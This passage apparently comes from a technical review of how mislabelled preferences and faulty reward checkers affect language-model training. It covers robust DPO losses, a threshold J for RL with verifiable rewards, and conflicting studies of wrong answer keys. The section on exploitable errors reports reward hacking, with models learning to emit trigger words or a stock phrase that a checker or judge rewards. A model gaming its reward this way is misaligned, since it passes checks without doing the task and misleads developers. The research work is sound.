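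| | Dr.DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Length-dependent | DPO | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| | Dr.DPO | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |

Flipping 10% of preference labels based on length harmed DPO more than flipping 40% at random. Dr.DPO helped against random flips, but it did worse than ordinary DPO when 20% or more of the labels were flipped based on length.

Which pairs are mislabeled also matters. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward signal almost disappeared, but flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. If the same holds in mathematics, labeling errors would do the most harm on near misses, which several of the methods above are designed to collect.

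Systematic errors also occur outside experiments. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the chat dataset used in several studies above. Nobody noticed the bug until months after the release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Losses that correct for flips

A developer who knows the share of flipped labels can adjust the loss for it. Conservative DPO, which *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives, gives each label a weight of $1-e$ and its opposite a weight of $e$. This stops the model from assigning too high a probability to the label on any one pair, but it further shrinks a margin that the flips have already reduced. With 10% flips and an assumed rate of 10%, 82% of the weight remains on the correct preference, and the margin that minimizes the loss drops from 2.20 with the flips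 alone to 1.52.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) subtracts the opposite label instead of adding it. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) - e\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_r, y_c)}{1-2e}.$$

The terms for the wrong label cancel when averaged over random flips, leaving the clean DPO loss, but the estimate is less stable. The two weights are 1.5 and −0.5 at 25% flips and 5.5 and −4.5 at 45%, and the formula is undefined at 50%. It also requires the right value of $e$, which developers seldom know. The *Guide* puts most annotation noise at 5% to 20%, while Wang and colleagues cite a range of 20% to 40%.

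Wang and colleagues propose a loss that tolerates a guess, provided it is not too low:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{m} + a}{e^{m} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\hat e}{1-\hat e}.$$

Here $m$ is the margin in favour of the response labelled better, $\hat e$ is the assumed share of flipped labels, and the $e$ in $e^m$ is the base of natural logarithms. When $\hat e = 0$, this is the ordinary loss. With an assumed share of 10%, a pair with a margin of −5 gets a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.99, so labels that the model strongly contradicts have little effect on training. The best solution provably remains correct if the true share is lower than assumed. However, the model might strongly contradict a correct label because the worse response contains a convincing error, and one of the most useful pairs would then have little effect.

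All three losses assume that every label is equally likely to be flipped. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives each pair its own flip probability, which suits systematic errors better but requires a way to predict them. These methods come mostly from work on general preferences, where nobody can look up the right label. In mathematics, it may be easier to check the answer again.

### The threshold J

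Reinforcement learning has a similar threshold. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call the share of wrong traces that earn a reward the false-positive rate, and the share of right traces that don't the false-negative rate. They then define

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}.$$

This is the difference between a right trace's chance of a reward and a wrong trace's chance. Under GRPO, a right trace's advantage therefore exceeds a wrong trace's by $J/s$ on average, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If $p$ is the model's probability of a wrong answer and $\eta$ the learning rate, the simplest version of their model gives

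$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so errors become rarer when $J$ is above zero and more common when it is below.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, $J$ is 0.7. Right traces get a reward 90% of the time and wrong ones 20%, so their average advantages are about +0.70 and −0.70. With a false positive rate of 60% and a false negative rate of 50%, $J$ is −0.1. Right traces get a reward 50% of the time and wrong ones 60%, so their average advantages are −0.10 and +0.10. In both cases 55% of traces get a reward, so a developer couldn't use the average reward to tell the two cases apart.

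Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping test results at random. The table shows the share of new problems the model solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
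| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is steeper than expected for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer responses, which the training software cut off and gave no reward. That would have added false negatives and lowered $J$ further.

They conclude that noise slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy, so that at $J = 0.5$ training takes about twice as long. The experiment can't confirm this because it ended after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind. In their own theory, the claim also doesn't hold when training includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Training then settles at a balance point that depends on $J$, and noise lowers final accuracy as well.

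### Errors a model can exploit

The threshold assumes that errors are random. If the checker rewards a particular feature, the model can learn to produce it, and $J$ changes during training. Suppose a checker accepts every right trace and also any wrong trace that contains a certain word, and 2% of wrong traces contain it. $J$ starts at 0.98. Once every trace contains the word, $J$ is 0 and the reward no longer favours right answers.

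Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment of this kind by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks. The model solved 85.6% of problems at the first attempt when trained with clean rewards, but 0.6% when the checker also rewarded the word "python". With a checker that accepted any answer opening with "Certainly", it solved 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Gupta and Joshi also review a study in which a language-model judge tended to accept generic openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

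A faulty answer key causes a different kind of systematic error. Every right trace for the affected problem goes unrewarded, so the false-negative rate is 100% and $J$ is at most 0 for that problem, even if the average over the whole data set is good. If the key gives 7,000 for the bakery problem, the model never produces that answer, so no trace earns a reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the key gives 14 and a quarter of the model's wrong traces end in 14, $J$ is −0.25 and training favours those wrong traces.

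Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call these inactive and active noisy labels. Even the inactive kind lowered test scores in their experiments. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some answers with strings the model was unlikely to produce. Its average over six tests was 44.5% with 10% of the labels replaced, 38.7% with 30% and 36.1% with 50%. Before this training, the model scored 24.8%.

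### Two studies of wrong answer keys

Two studies from the spring of 2026 seem to disagree about how much mislabeling a model can tolerate. In March, Zhu and Kang challenged earlier reports that models learn well from entirely wrong labels in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). They sampled 20 labels from a data set that Shao and colleagues had built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers marked wrong, and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent form.

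Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to each problem, compared the labels with these lists by program and with a second model, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.5 to 10 points lower after training on these labels than after training on correct ones. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format, and with several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. The model already tended to give these wrong answers, so the labels were easy to learn, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels.

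Rahman, Shen and colleagues reported in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026) that models trained with up to 30% wrong labels usually did almost as well as those trained with clean ones.

| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B for mathematics | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Problems | Mathematics, 12,769 with wrong labels | Mathematics, science and graph puzzles, usually 2,048 |
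| Choice of problems | From an existing set of the model's wrong answers | Only problems the model solved 1 to 15 times out of 16 |
| Wrong labels | The model's own wrong answers, rechecked | The model's most frequent wrong answer |
| Few wrong labels | 1.5 points lost at 10%, clear losses at 20–30% | Close to clean up to 30% in most settings |
| Many wrong labels | 9.8 points lost at 100% | Qwen still gained at 70% in mathematics and science; other pairings got worse from 50% |

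Gupta and Joshi explain a similar dispute by the type of error. Studies that found an imperfect checker good enough mostly used random flips. Lv and colleagues, for example, flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Zhu and Kang instead used labels that follow the model's own mistakes. This difference explains the older dispute well but not the one between March and April, because Rahman and colleagues also used the model's own most frequent mistakes.

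The share of wrong labels and the choice of baseline explain more of the difference between these results. Zhu and Kang's largest losses come from data with no correct labels at all. When 30% of labels are wrong, most problems still push the model in the right direction, and because all problems share the same parameters, this can help on the mislabelled ones too. Yang and colleagues saw accuracy on mislabelled problems rise at first along with accuracy on clean ones, and fall behind only later. Rahman and colleagues also say that Qwen keeps its gains at 70%, meaning that it still improves on the untrained model. Zhu and Kang compare with a model trained on clean labels, so a model can improve a good deal over the untrained one and still score several points below their baseline.

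Some of the labels that Rahman counted as wrong may also have been correct. If the share of such labels were the same as in the older data set, a nominal 30% of wrong labels would really be about 25%. The choice of problems probably helped too, since the model could sometimes solve each problem.

The model's earlier training also matters. Llama's training reward in mathematics was almost the same whatever the share of wrong labels, so the model apparently fit wrong answers as easily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues found that many of its correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them. When they gave a Llama base model more mathematical text and then had it imitate long reasoning traces, it learned even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Imitating only the final solutions worked much less well.

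Much of the evidence that training tolerates wrong labels comes from Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use Qwen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, so it has probably seen many of them before. Training it with random rewards raised its score on that test by 21.4 points. A good MATH-500 score after training on noisy labels may therefore be weak evidence about the labels.

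The strongest evidence that wrong labels matter in practice comes from outside mathematics. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries, and found human errors in 372 of them. They corrected the errors and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on each version. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original labels. The errors were natural, and most of the models were far larger than those in the mathematics experiments.

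### Repairing the labels

Corrections to the algorithm have helped with random errors but not with faulty answer keys. Zhu and Kang tried five improved methods on data with 50% wrong labels, including one that adjusts rewards for known error rates. That method didn't help even when given the true error rates, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data.

When rule-based checkers reject correct answers, checking again works better. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that uses a small language model to recheck only the rejected answers. It raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer, but nobody has reported how often it accepts wrong answers.

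Yang and colleagues replace a label with the model's most common answer if that answer's share has been growing over training and it was also the most common answer in earlier rounds. If the label for the bakery problem is 14 but 18 remains the majority answer and its share keeps growing, the label becomes 18. With half the labels wrong and inactive, this raised the average from 36.1% to 44.9%, about the level reached with 10% wrong. Across all noise levels, the gain averaged 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones.

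The method fails where the model is consistently mistaken, because a wrong answer can also gain a growing majority. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. On hard problems, a developer may still need an outside check to find the faulty labels.
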